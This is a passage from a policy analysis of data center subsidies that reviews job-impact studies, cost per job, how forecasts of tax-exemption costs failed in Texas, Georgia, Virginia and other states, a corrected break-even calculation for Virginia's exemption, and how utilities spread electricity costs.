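At the other extreme, the accounting firm PwC estimated that data centers employed 603,000 people directly in 2023 and supported 4.7 million jobs. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, objects that PwC counted everyone in the government's industry code for data processing, hosting and related services, which covers many businesses that do not run data centers. PwC's ranking of the states supports the objection. California, Texas and Florida had the most data center jobs, while Virginia, which has the most data center capacity, came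 ninth.

The same code also makes national trends hard to interpret. Writing for the Census Bureau, Foote and Wilkie-Rogers (2025) report that data center employment grew by more than 60% between 2016 and 2023. Hicks points out that since 2010 the data processing category has gained 256,000 jobs while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000. Some of that gain may be people doing similar work for the same companies under a different code.

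### What subsidized firms have delivered

Economists can avoid multipliers by comparing the place that won a project with the place that came second. The runner-up also made the company's final list, so its later growth is a reasonable guide to how the winner would have grown without the project.

In *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives*, Slattery and Zidar (2020) compared places across the United States that won large deals with the runners-up. The average deal was worth $178 million and came with a promise of 1,500 jobs. Employment in the firm's own broad industry rose by about 1,500 more in the winning places, so the firms seem to have created roughly as many jobs as they promised. But Slattery and Zidar did not find strong evidence that the wider economy grew faster. Their comparison measures the effect of getting the firm, whether or not the subsidy attracted it.

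Supporters of large subsidies often rely on an earlier study of this type, *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010), which compared existing factories in counties that won a large new plant with factories in the runner-up counties. Five years after the plant opened, productivity was about 12 percent higher at the factories in the winning counties. The gain was larger for factories that used similar workers and technology to the new plant, which suggests that ideas and skilled people moved between them.

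Later researchers have struggled to find the same effect. Patrick and Partridge (2022), in *Agglomeration Spillovers and Persistence*, used confidential census records on individual plants and found little evidence that the average heavily subsidized plant raised its neighbors' productivity. Slattery and Zidar, who studied a larger and more recent set of deals, describe the evidence on productivity as mixed.

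Even if the 2010 result is right, it probably has little bearing on data centers. A car plant with 2,000 workers trains people who later move to other firms, and it buys parts from nearby suppliers. A data center with 50 workers has far fewer people who could move to other firms, and its servers come from outside the region.

### Counties with data centers compared with counties without

In four separate projects, economists have tested how data centers affect local jobs. The main problem is that companies often choose counties that are already growing, so a county that gains jobs after a data center opens might have gained them anyway.

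In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel* (2026), Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech's business school compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. They report that employment rose by about 0.9 percent in the first three years and about 3.5 percent in the longer term. Wages eventually rose by 5 percent and building permits by 16 percent. Employment rose by 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties, but the gains in jobs and wages were negligible in less populous counties.

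Yue and Zeng explain the difference by noting that metropolitan counties already have contractors, equipment suppliers and engineers who can take on the work, while rural counties have to bring them in from outside. Rural counties did see a small fall in unemployment, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, and they may still gain tax revenue.

The rural result is plausible because a facility with fewer than 100 permanent workers can hardly change a whole county's employment. The metropolitan result is harder to attribute to one building. In a county with 100,000 jobs, 4.1 percent is 4,100 jobs, so a data center with 200 workers would have to support about 20 jobs elsewhere for each job on site. Enrico Moretti, one of the economists behind the 2010 factory study, estimated that each new job in an industry that sells outside the area supports about 1.6 other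 local jobs, or about 2.5 in high technology. Later data centers probably explain part of the gap, because Yue and Zeng found larger gains in counties that attracted several within five years. The rest may be growth that would have happened anyway.

### Why one team revised its results

Dany Bahar and Greg Wright first reported similar gains and then changed their comparison. In their May 2026 draft, they studied 93 counties that received their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. Using a method called synthetic control, they compared each county with a weighted average of counties that had no large data center, with weights chosen to match its employment path before the data center opened. They treated any later gap in employment as the effect of the data center.

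After six years, private employment was 4 to 5 percent higher than in the weighted average. That came to about 4,400 jobs in the median county, including 700 in construction and 500 in the information sector. Wages were about 3 percent higher. Roughly half of the counties attracted further data centers, so the estimates include the effects of those as well as the first.

In the current Brookings version, Bahar and Wright compare places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. The places with canceled projects are a better comparison because a company had already judged them suitable. Bahar and Wright also roughly doubled the number of facilities in their data, to about 1,500, and found 52 canceled projects.

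In the decade after the first large data center opened, employment rose 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. In a typical county, this means about 100 to 200 jobs, depending on the type of facility. Wages did not change. House prices rose 2 to 5 percent, although the brief's draft had found no statistically significant increase. The revised brief gives no estimate for total employment.

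Counties with data centers were already growing faster than others before the facilities arrived, so simple comparisons overstate the effect on jobs, according to Bahar and Wright. Matching counties on past growth, as they did in the draft, reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because a company may know about a planned highway or housing development that does not yet appear in employment records. They changed the sample and the comparison at the same time, so the separate effect of each is unclear, but the better comparison group is the more likely reason for the smaller results. The old estimate of a 4 to 5 percent gain is still in circulation, for example in a report by Straight Arrow.

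The new comparison has its own weaknesses. Fifty-two projects is a small group, and companies cancel for reasons that may affect jobs. The comparison overstates the benefit of a data center if a company pulled out because the local economy was weakening, and may understate it if prosperous residents blocked the project.

The results for particular industries also changed when the study was revised. In a note to the earlier draft, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, Bahar and Wright (2026) found that telecommunications jobs grew strongly in counties with either type of data center. In the revised study, those jobs grew only in counties with hyperscale data centers. They also attributed the growth in data processing jobs, in the note, to the operators' own staff. If that is still right, the 56 percent mostly reflects jobs at the data centers themselves, measured against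 a small industry, and is not evidence that other technology firms moved in.

### Using worldwide growth to isolate the effect

Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and two colleagues used a different approach, called a shift-share design. To isolate growth in data centers that was unrelated to a county's economic prospects, they predicted each county's data center growth from its long-standing suitability for data centers (the "share") and the industry's growth outside the United States (the "shift"). When the industry grows worldwide, a suitable county should gain more data centers than an unsuitable one, whatever is happening to its own economy. They then checked whether counties with more predicted growth also gained more jobs.

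The design works only if a county's suitability for data centers affects jobs solely through data centers. In the May 2026 version of *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues measured suitability by a county's distance from a long-haul fiber connection and by its share of the nation's urban college population in 1980. Cities with many college graduates have grown for many reasons besides data centers, so the college measure is a doubtful choice.

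The data covered about 3,100 counties from 1995 to 2020. Each roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue was associated with 3.9 percent higher total employment and 29 percent higher data processing employment. The researchers then compared counties only with others in the same state (state fixed effects), so that fast growth across a state such as Texas would not count as an effect of its data centers. The estimate for total employment fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on construction employment almost vanished, while the effect on data processing employment was still about 25 percent.

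In the latest version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both measures of suitability. They now use the points where a data center can connect to the main fiber lines and terrain that made long-distance routes cheap to build, because companies often laid fiber along railroads. The new measure is more credible because it does not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern data center boom. They again find positive effects on total employment, construction and wages, and sustained increases in house prices. The May employment estimate did not hold up when counties were compared only within the same state, so the new estimate needs the same check before anyone relies on it.

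Their wage result conflicts less with Brookings than it seems to. In the May version, a county's total wages and its number of tax returns both rose by 5.9 percent, which fits a county with more earners and about the same pay for each. House prices rose by about 18 percentage points over 25 years, a period when the average county's prices rose by 109 points. Higher prices benefit homeowners but raise costs for renters and first-time buyers.

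### The evidence from Texas

Hicks studied all 254 Texas counties, using quarterly employment data and the state's public list of data centers registered for its tax break. He compared the change in employment in counties after they got a data center with the change in counties that did not get one. He calls his results preliminary.

Hicks found a very small, statistically insignificant job loss in the information sector as a whole. He estimated a gain of 153 data processing and hosting jobs for each data center, but this was also not significant. The only clear gain was about 195 jobs in nonresidential building construction. He could not use the same method for construction as a whole because counties that later got data centers were already following a different trend from other counties.

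Hicks concludes that data centers have effectively no net effect on information jobs. He found that a narrow category of computing jobs grew when a data center opened, but losses at other information businesses in the same county offset the gain. *Where the CHIPS Fall* reports that hiring at new semiconductor facilities in Maricopa County, Arizona, similarly offset cuts at existing ones.

"Zero" is stronger than his evidence allows. His estimate of 153 jobs has a wide margin of error, so it is compatible with no effect but also with the 100 to 200 jobs in the Brookings study. Hicks also counted data centers without regard to size, so a small facility in Dallas counts as much as a large campus. His dates come from applications for the tax break, and some companies may have started hiring much later.

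### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the main results. The figures for Alvarez and colleagues come from the May 2026 version and apply to each 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue.

| Study | Comparison | Total jobs | Data processing jobs | Wages | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Places with canceled projects | No estimate | Up 56%, or about 100 to 200 jobs | No change | Up 2% to 5% |
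| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without data centers | Up 3.5%; metropolitan 4.1%, rural negligible | No estimate | Up 5% | No estimate |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties with less predicted growth | Up 3.9%; not significant within states | Up 29% | County total up 5.9% | Up 18 points over 25 years |
| Hicks | Other Texas counties | No estimate | Up 153 per data center, not significant | No estimate | No estimate |

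Job estimates depend heavily on which counties researchers use for comparison. Researchers who compare data center counties with counties that never attracted a project find thousands of jobs. When Bahar and Wright switched to counties where projects were canceled, they found one or two hundred. The smaller number also fits the staffing figures companies gave Virginia's auditors, while the larger ones require multipliers far above Moretti's.

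The researchers also measure different things. Yue and Zeng follow a county after its first data center, including any that come later, while Alvarez and colleagues measure the total scale of the industry in a county. The Brookings job estimate covers the industries closest to data centers, so it leaves out construction workers and restaurant staff. A council should add some jobs for them but has no good evidence for adding thousands.

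These studies all describe an older type of data center. The data in the May version of Alvarez and colleagues end in 2020, and the Brookings and Texas data end in 2024. A county with ten years of results must have had its data center by 2014, long before the AI boom. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that most existing data centers draw less than 100 megawatts, while new requests for grid connections generally exceed that and can approach 1,000 megawatts for one facility.

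A campus ten times larger will employ more people, and several years of construction may keep a large workforce in a small county for longer than the researchers could observe. But AI equipment costs more per square foot than ordinary servers, so each dollar invested may create even fewer permanent jobs. Companies are also building some of the largest campuses in rural areas, where Yue and Zeng found the smallest effects.

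### Cost per job

Officials and critics often summarize a deal by its subsidy per job. That figure depends heavily on which jobs are counted, as a deal described by Slattery and Zidar shows. In 2008 Tennessee and its local governments offered Volkswagen a package worth $558 million to build a car plant in Chattanooga. It included tax credits and abatements, $81 million of property, $43 million for roads and $30 million for worker training. Volkswagen promised 2,000 jobs and almost $1 billion of investment.

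Dividing $558 million by 2,000 gives $279,000 per promised job. State officials forecast 14,000 jobs in total, or six elsewhere for every job at the plant, which reduces the cost to about $40,000 per job. With Moretti's multiplier of 1.6 jobs elsewhere per plant job, the total would be 5,200 jobs and the cost about $107,000 each.

These figures all assume that Volkswagen would not have come without the package. Across many deals, an analyst can correct for this by dividing the cost per job by the but-for share. At 12.7 percent, the median in Bartik's review, deals like this one would cost about $2.2 million per job that the subsidies caused. At 25 percent, they would cost $1.1 million. The true share for such a large package may be higher, because Slattery found in separate work that subsidies influence where the largest plants go. Bartik puts the typical cost at about $200,000 per job caused,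 a figure quoted in AIER's *Plan of Record*, a research plan on data centers.

Tax breaks for data centers cost much more per permanent job. On Walczak's $1 billion site, the sales tax exemption saves the owner $58.3 million in the first year and $9.7 million in each later year, or about $243 million over 20 years. With 50 permanent workers, that is $4.9 million per job, or about $243,000 per job-year (one person working for one year), which is probably more than the worker earns. The Volkswagen package costs about $14,000 per job-year over the same period. Including the 940 job-years of construction lowers the data center's cost to about $125,000 per job-year.

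A cost-per-job ratio can mislead. Analysts can make it smaller by counting construction job-years as permanent jobs, or larger by leaving construction out. Georgia's exemption had a net cost of about $290 million in 2025, which comes to $177,000 for each operations job in the auditors' corrected count, or $29,000 per job if temporary construction jobs count equally. Readers also need to know whether the cost covers one year or the life of the deal, and whether it includes local tax breaks, land and power discounts.

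The ratio also gives every job equal weight. A job for an unemployed resident is worth more to a county than one for a technician who moves there from another data center or commutes from the next county. Slattery and Zidar found that poorer places pay more per job, which can be reasonable if residents have few alternatives, but only if they get the jobs. Officials should therefore ask how many workers will be local, how many will work for contractors and what the jobs will pay.

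Cost per job is least useful when jobs are a small part of what a project brings. Suppose a county waives $5 million a year in tax for a data center with 50 workers, and the company still pays $20 million a year in other taxes. The tax break costs $100,000 per job per year, which looks very high. Yet if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the county is $20 million a year better off, less whatever it spends on services for the site. If the company would have come anyway, the county has lost $5 million a year.

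## Forecasting the tax revenue and the cost of the tax break

Data centers employ few people, so the case for subsidizing one depends mainly on the taxes it pays. Officials have to forecast both that revenue and the tax they will waive, and their forecasts of the waived tax have been far too low.

### What a data center pays

The owner pays property tax on the land and buildings. In many states, local governments also tax the equipment inside. Workers pay income tax, and sales tax on much of what they buy. According to Virginia's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report*, localities there get most of their data center revenue from real estate and business property taxes. The state gets most of its data center revenue from income and sales taxes paid by workers, including people elsewhere whose jobs the data centers support.

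Equipment loses taxable value quickly. Suppose a company installs $100 million of servers in a county with a 4 percent equipment tax, and the assessor values them at 50 percent of cost in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The county collects $2 million in the first year and $400,000 in the fifth, or $6 million in all. When the company replaces the servers, the schedule starts again at 50 percent of the new servers' cost.

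The forecast therefore depends heavily on how often the company replaces its servers. With replacement every five years, the county in this example averages $1.2 million a year. If the company replaces them every three years, as many AI sites do, the average rises to $1.6 million. If it keeps them for seven years at the 10 percent value, the average falls to just under $1 million. Virginia's officials still assume five years but note that more companies are moving to longer cycles.

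Local rules matter even more. JLARC calculated what Virginia counties would collect over five years from a data center with $150 million of computer equipment, and the totals ranged from $0.4 million to $10.8 million. Virginia lets localities tax data center computers at a special rate, and some have cut that rate sharply to attract the industry. A county that copies a neighbor's revenue forecast without checking the neighbor's rate and depreciation schedule could be wrong by a factor of 27.

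A data center costs a local government little in services because its small staff adds few cars to the roads and few children to the schools. The county therefore keeps more of each tax dollar than it would from a warehouse or factory with hundreds of workers.

### Loudoun County's revenue and its risk

Loudoun County, Virginia, has benefited more from data centers than almost any other place. By JLARC's count, data centers paid 31 percent of the county's local tax revenue in fiscal year 2023. The higher figure of almost 45 percent probably refers to a different year or a different measure of revenue. Local officials told JLARC that the money had allowed Loudoun and neighboring Prince William County to lower real estate tax rates and build up reserve funds.

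Few places can expect as much revenue from data centers as Loudoun County, Virginia. JLARC, the state's legislative audit commission, studied five Virginia localities with relatively mature data center markets, which were Loudoun, Prince William, Mecklenburg, Henrico and Fairfax. Data centers provided between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue. Prince William's share was 7 percent, mainly because its data center market was a third the size of Loudoun's. The share also depends on how much other property a county can tax, so one campus could provide a large share of a small rural county's revenue but only a small share of Fairfax's.

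Relying on one industry is risky for a county. If Loudoun's data center revenue fell by a fifth, the county would lose about 6 percent of its tax revenue, and other taxpayers would have to pay about 9 percent more to make up the loss. This could happen without any data center closing, because much of the equipment in a fast-growing market is new and the county taxes it at its highest value. On the schedule above, a county whose servers are all one or two years old taxes them at 45 percent of cost on average. If companies stop expanding and replace a fifth of their servers each year, the average falls to 30 percent, and the county loses a third of its equipment tax revenue.

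Reserve funds and spending the money on one-time projects, as Mecklenburg did when it built schools, both soften such a fall. A permanent cut in homeowners' tax rates is harder to reverse.

### Promised and collected property tax in Georgia

University of Georgia researchers estimated the property tax on a typical complex near Atlanta for the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts (2025). The tax on its three buildings and their equipment, worth more than $2 billion, would be $33.6 million at the area's average rate. Local governments would waive $5.9 million and collect $27.8 million. These figures are based on an average of four campuses, and local tax breaks for actual projects range from nothing to tens of millions of dollars.

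The county collects that much only if the assessor accepts the $2 billion value. Zachary Hansen reports in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* that QTS has called its four-building campus a multibillion-dollar investment, while Fulton County values it at about $223 million. Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, says that appraisers seem to ignore the values developers give when they apply for tax breaks. Fulton's chief appraiser replies that the county's commercial assessments passed the state's 2024 review.

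The gap between a data center's assessed value and the figures in the company's application may be smaller than it looks, because servers make up most of the cost and a county may list them separately from the land and buildings. A council can check by asking the assessor for separate values for land, buildings and equipment, and comparing each with the application.

Revenue also arrives slowly. Another QTS campus, in Fayetteville, now generates $1.2 million a year in property tax, up from $36,000 in 2021. That is still small for a project costing billions, and the head of the county's development authority doesn't expect residents to notice the benefit until 2027 or 2028. Lynn McKee, who directs the real estate program at Georgia State University, doubts that anyone knows what a data center built to today's standards will be worth in five or ten years. A 20-year forecast that assumes the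 building will keep its value ignores that uncertainty.

### Why the cost forecasts failed

A legislature normally decides each year how much to spend on a program. For a sales tax exemption, it sets the rules once, and the cost then depends on how much companies buy. A forecaster has to multiply the number of qualifying data centers by the average exempt purchases per center and by the tax rate, but knows only the tax rate in advance.

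Texas's first estimate appears in the Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 83rd Legislative Regular Session* (2013). The board expected the exemption to cost $5.4 million in 2014 and $16.9 million in 2018, assuming that one qualifying data center would open in the state every 15 months. Eight days earlier, the board had estimated that a looser version of the bill would cost $107.7 million in 2018. Legislators then limited each qualifying data center to a single occupant and raised the minimum investment from $150 million to $200 million.

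The low estimate held up for years. Only ten facilities had qualified by the end of fiscal year 2020, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks*. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) puts the annual cost at $5 million to $30 million from 2014 to 2022. The cost then passed $150 million in 2023 and will reach at least $1.3 billion in 2026. At the state's 6.25 percent rate, $1.3 billion in lost tax means about $21 billion of exempt purchases.

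The 2013 estimate counted only data centers that the board expected to open without the tax break, while the 2026 figure covers all exempt purchases. Georgia's evaluators estimated that 70 percent of the purchases in their state would have happened anyway. If the same share applies in Texas, the state is losing about $900 million in 2026, still more than 50 times the forecast for 2018.

Later forecasts also lagged behind the market. In 2023 the Texas comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, expected the state to waive $130 million in taxes in 2025, and two years later raised the figure to more than $1 billion. The comptroller's *Tax Exemptions & Tax Incidence Report* (2025) still relied on revenue projections from October 2023. In July 2026 the comptroller's chief revenue estimator told senators that the next estimate would be "significantly higher", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.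 By then the state had certified 138 data centers and expected to add about ten a month.

As a rough check, Texas would certify 120 data centers in a year at that pace, and each must invest at least $200 million over five years. If each invests only the minimum and spends 77.5 percent of it on exempt equipment, as in Walczak's model site, Texas will waive about $1.2 billion on that year's group. If the sites average $1 billion each instead, it will waive about $5.8 billion. The forecast therefore depends more on the size of the sites than on the terms of the law.

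The table compares early and recent figures for four states. Most of the early figures come from Bloomberg Tax. Georgia appears twice because it has separate exemptions for large data centers and for bulk purchases of computer equipment.

| State | Early figure | Recent figure | What the recent figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year | $1.94 billion, fiscal 2025 | State, regional and local tax, as companies reported it |
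| Texas | $5.4 million, fiscal 2014 | $1.3 billion, fiscal 2026 | State tax only; a forecast |
| Georgia, data center exemption | $10 million, 2020 | $625 million, 2026 | State tax only; a forecast |
| Georgia, both exemptions | $327 million, forecast in 2025 for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion, new forecast for fiscal 2026 | State and local tax |
| Illinois | $10 million, first year of program | $370 million, fourth year | Sales and use tax |

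Most of the difference between Georgia's $2.5 billion and Texas's $1.3 billion comes from what the states count. Georgia's figure includes $1.1 billion of local tax and purchases by technology companies under the second exemption. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026) reported that Georgia had raised its forecast by 664 percent in eight months.

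Repeal would recover much less than $2.5 billion. In estimates published by the Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget, Georgia State University researchers expected a 2026 bill to bring the state between $365 million and $479 million in fiscal year 2027 and localities at most $418 million. The bill would end the data center exemption and bar data centers from the equipment exemption. Other technology companies would keep the equipment exemption, which explains some of the gap. Legislators who want to spend the proceeds of a repeal need an estimate of the revenue it would raise, rather than of the tax break's cost.

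Virginia's earlier estimates missed part of the cost of its exemption. JLARC published higher figures in 2024 because the state had begun to require companies to report their exempt purchases. The rest of the increase came from growth in investment. Companies using the exemption invested $37 billion in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and $80 billion in the next two.

Illinois awarded its exemption to 6 projects in 2020 and 27 by 2024, according to a Good Jobs First study quoted by Hong (2026) in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*. The number of projects rose about fourfold, while the annual cost rose 37-fold in roughly the same period. Projects approved early may have bought most of their equipment later, but larger purchases per project must explain much of the increase.

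Ohio approved each project separately, but its agreements contain no dollar limit, so costs could still exceed the state's estimates. When the state signed Amazon's 2014 agreement, which could run until 2055, it expected to waive $77 million. Zach Schiller of Policy Matters Ohio, a group that opposes the exemption, told Bloomberg Tax that the cost could reach 20 times that. The 19 agreements active in early 2026 were estimated at signing to cost a combined $549 million. According to AutoInformed, the state lost $1.6 billion in 2025 alone.

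A cap would have made these forecasts less important. If a legislature limits the program to $200 million a year, a forecasting error affects how many companies get the exemption but not the budget. Companies dislike caps because they can't be sure of getting the exemption when they choose a site. Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the Texas Senate's finance committee and voted for the exemption in 2013, now says that "no tax exemption should operate on autopilot."

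### States that do not publish the cost

Fourteen states do not disclose how much they lose to data center tax breaks, according to the Good Jobs First study described in *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (Hardy, 2026). They are Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. Indiana is on the list although it has released a running total of $655 million through 2025. Most of that total is recent, and more than 83 percent of the 2025 amount went to Amazon.

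The accounting board's Statement 77, usually called GASB 77, applies to agreements in which a company promises something in return for a tax break. A government that follows the rule must report in the notes to its financial statements how much revenue it gave up that year. It must also report revenue it lost through another government's agreements, so a county should list the local sales tax that its state waived.

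Whether the rule covers a data center exemption depends on its form. Virginia requires each operator to sign a memorandum with investment and job targets, which is very close to what the rule describes. A state that exempts every data center without conditions has a stronger argument that it has made no agreement. Even where the rule applies, it covers only the past year and doesn't require a forecast or, in general, the names of the companies.

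Legislators can request a cost estimate when none has been published. In Wisconsin, a state senator requested one from the Legislative Fiscal Bureau, which advises the legislature on the budget. The bureau projected that four planned data centers would cost the state $1.5 billion during construction and $269 million a year afterwards. The bureau could do this because it had a short list of projects with announced costs, and most states have such a list.

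### Checking Virginia's calculation

Virginia has published enough data to test whether an exemption pays for itself. The state's January 2026 biennial report covers fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), which recruits companies and signs the exemption agreements, made the estimates. An outside expert from the University of Virginia reviewed the model, but VEDP has an interest in the result, and its president argues for the exemption in a letter accompanying the report.

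The calculation has three inputs. C is the exempted tax, which companies put at $3.23 billion on $54.8 billion of equipment and software. R is the other state and local tax from data centers, which VEDP estimated at $5.35 billion by projecting five years of revenue from each year's investment and jobs. The but-for share, b, is 90 percent, which VEDP took from JLARC's 2019 study.

VEDP subtracted C from R and reported net revenue of $2.11 billion. It then estimated that without the exemption, one tenth of the data centers would still have come and would have paid a tenth of R plus a tenth of C, or $858 million. VEDP reported the difference, $1.25 billion, as the amount Virginia and its localities would lose without the exemption.

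The mistake is in the first step. Suppose a data center pays $5 million in property and payroll taxes, and the state waives $3 million of sales tax on its servers. The treasury receives $5 million. Subtracting the $3 million would make sense only if the $5 million had included it, and VEDP's R appears not to include the exempted tax:

- When VEDP estimated revenue without the exemption, it added a tenth of C to a tenth of R. If R already included C, that step would count the same tax twice.
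- VEDP's five-year estimate of state revenue from fiscal year 2024 is $726 million. The state's 4.3 percent sales tax on that year's exempt purchases would have come to about $930 million by itself, so R can't include it.
- Among the limitations of its analysis, VEDP notes that the program's effective cost would exclude tax on data centers that would not otherwise have come.

With the exemption, then, the governments collect R. Without it, they collect both kinds of tax from the data centers that would have come anyway, which is (1 − b)(R + C). The gain from the exemption is the difference:

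Gain = R − (1 − b)(R + C) = b(R + C) − C

The exemption breaks even when the share is C / (R + C). With VEDP's totals, that is 3.23 / 8.58, or about 38 percent. VEDP's accounting subtracts C once more, which doubles the threshold to about 75 percent.

### The state loses where localities gain

VEDP did not split the exempted tax between the state and localities, but the tax rates allow a close estimate. The state's 4.3 percent rate on $54.8 billion comes to about $2.36 billion, which leaves $0.88 billion as the local and regional share. JLARC's estimates for fiscal year 2023 support this split. The state gave up $683 million of the $928.6 million that companies saved, and the same proportion here would make its share $2.38 billion.

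In VEDP's estimate, localities collect $3.63 billion of the tax revenue and the state collects $1.72 billion. Localities receive about two thirds of the revenue and give up about a quarter of the exempted tax.

The next table gives the gain or loss at but-for shares of 90 percent (Virginia's figure), 30 percent (Georgia's), and 25 percent (the top of Bartik's range for ordinary incentives). Only the $1.25 billion is VEDP's own result. The other amounts come from applying the two formulas to VEDP's totals, and no agency has published them.

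| But-for share | VEDP's accounting, all governments | Corrected, all governments | Corrected, state | Corrected, localities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | +$1.25 billion | +$4.49 billion | +$1.31 billion | +$3.18 billion |
| 30 percent | −$3.89 billion | −$0.66 billion | −$1.13 billion | +$0.47 billion |
| 25 percent | −$4.32 billion | −$1.09 billion | −$1.34 billion | +$0.25 billion |
| Break-even share | 75 percent | 38 percent | 58 percent | 19 percent |

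VEDP's accounting understates the exemption's benefit by $3.23 billion, regardless of the but-for share, which is the share of investment that would not have happened without the exemption. At the 90 percent share VEDP assumed, the gain should have been $4.49 billion. The assumed share matters more than the accounting error, though, because at Georgia's 30 percent the corrected result is a loss. The evidence does not show whether Virginia's true share is above or below the break-even point of 38 percent.

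The localities come out ahead at all three shares, while the state gains only if most of the investment came because of the exemption. County officials and state budget writers can therefore disagree about the program and both be right. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center company Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it is "effectively a tax sourcing question", because revenue moves from the state's sales tax to local property tax. That is true only of projects that would have come anyway. The gains also go to only a few places, and residents of a Virginia county with no data centers share the state's loss while their county gets none of the property tax. In 2026, after a budget dispute, Virginia kept the exemption but taxed data centers' electricity (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

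JLARC's estimate of the state's revenue is lower than VEDP's. In 2024 it put the return at 48 cents for each state dollar spent on the exemption. If that return comes only from the 90 percent of investment that JLARC credits to the exemption, all the data centers return about 53 cents for each dollar of tax exempted. The state's break-even share would then be about 65 percent instead of 58 percent.

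### What the calculation leaves out

The corrected table still depends on VEDP's estimate of R, and several problems with that estimate affect the state more than the localities.

- VEDP seems to count many workers' taxes twice. It projected five years of revenue from each year's jobs, including jobs that already existed, and then added the two projections together. Someone who worked at a data center throughout would appear in both projections for 2025 to 2028.
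- It treated every existing job as at risk, because a data center might become obsolete and close if its owner stopped replacing equipment. Some owners would surely have replaced their servers and paid the tax.
- R includes taxes from about 22,000 jobs elsewhere in the economy, which VEDP estimated with an input-output model. Some of those people would have had other jobs.
- The projections stop after five years, but buildings pay property tax for decades. This understates the localities' revenue.
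- VEDP had no data on local tax breaks and did not subtract the cost of public services or any rise in other customers' electricity bills. It also left out some smaller taxes, such as the one on electricity use.
- Companies reported their own purchases and savings, and the state did not check them.

Most of the state's revenue comes from workers, so the first three problems matter most for the state. If state revenue were actually half of VEDP's figure, the state's break-even share would rise from 58 to 73 percent. Doubling local revenue to allow for later years of property tax would lower the localities' break-even share from 19 to 11 percent.

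An Ohio estimate shows how much the result depends on R. In 2025 the research arm of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, a business group, predicted that repealing the state's exemption would cut data center investment by about a third and lower total tax revenue by about $500 million. That implies a but-for share of about a third. By the formula, repeal would then lower revenue only if data centers pay more than twice as much in other taxes as the exemption waives. Virginia's data centers pay about 1.7 times as much, by VEDP's generous estimate. Ohio later disclosed that the exemption had cost $1.6 billion in 2025, which makes the condition harder to meet.

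### Applying the formula to a local deal

The break-even share is the fraction of the tax bill that the government waives, since R + C is the full bill and C is the waived part. To break even, a county that waives half of a project's taxes needs at least a 50 percent chance that the tax break brings the project, and a county that waives a tenth needs at least a 10 percent chance.

On the typical complex near Atlanta, local governments waive $5.9 million of a $33.6 million tax bill, or about 18 percent. The Development Authority of Fulton County gave Microsoft's $1.8 billion project in Union City a $75 million break, or 27 percent of the bill, and expects local governments to collect the other $198 million. For the Edged Atlanta data center, on a former rail yard that had generated no property tax, the authority waived $32 million, or 33 percent, and expects $65 million in tax over ten years.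 That is slightly more than the 30 percent share Georgia's evaluators estimated for the state exemption, so the authority needed evidence that its offer was more decisive than the average one. Counting tax collected after the ten years would lower the 33 percent threshold, provided the building keeps its value.

The cost of public services raises the break-even chance. If the Union City site cost local governments $40 million over the same period, subtracting that from the $273 million bill would make the chance 75 / 233, or 32 percent. The calculation should also include the county's share of any sales tax that the state waives. The county can't get that money back by refusing the local abatement, but it is part of what the project costs residents, and a council should see it before voting.

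## Settling who pays for the electricity

A data center pays property tax to one county, but its utility spreads costs across all its customers, including households in counties with no data centers. A council voting on an abatement needs to know whether the project will raise other customers' bills and who has agreed to pay if the company uses less power than it reserved.

### How a large customer changes other people's bills

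Some of a utility's costs, such as fuel, rise and fall with the amount of electricity it sells. Others, mainly for power plants, transmission lines and local wires, are fixed. Regulators let the utility recover both through its rates.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center that draws about 230 megawatts around the clock adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If the existing plants and lines have room for it, and the utility spends only $100 million a year more, the average falls to 9.2 cents and all customers pay less per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to spend $300 million a year on new plants and lines, the average rises to 10.8 cents. The average stays at 10 cents if the added spending is $200 million a year, or 10 cents for each new kilowatt-hour. Regulators can also charge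 the data center the whole $300 million, so that other customers pay what they paid before.

Electricity bills cover the price of power as well as fixed costs, and a new data center can raise that price, even for power the utility was already buying for households. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and turn to more expensive ones as demand rises, and in a wholesale market the last plant they need sets the price for all of them.

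Other customers also risk paying stranded costs, meaning the costs of equipment that nobody needs. A utility recovers the cost of a power plant or line over 20 to 40 years. If the data center closes early, or never uses the power it asked for, the remaining customers pay what is left.

### Capacity prices in the PJM region

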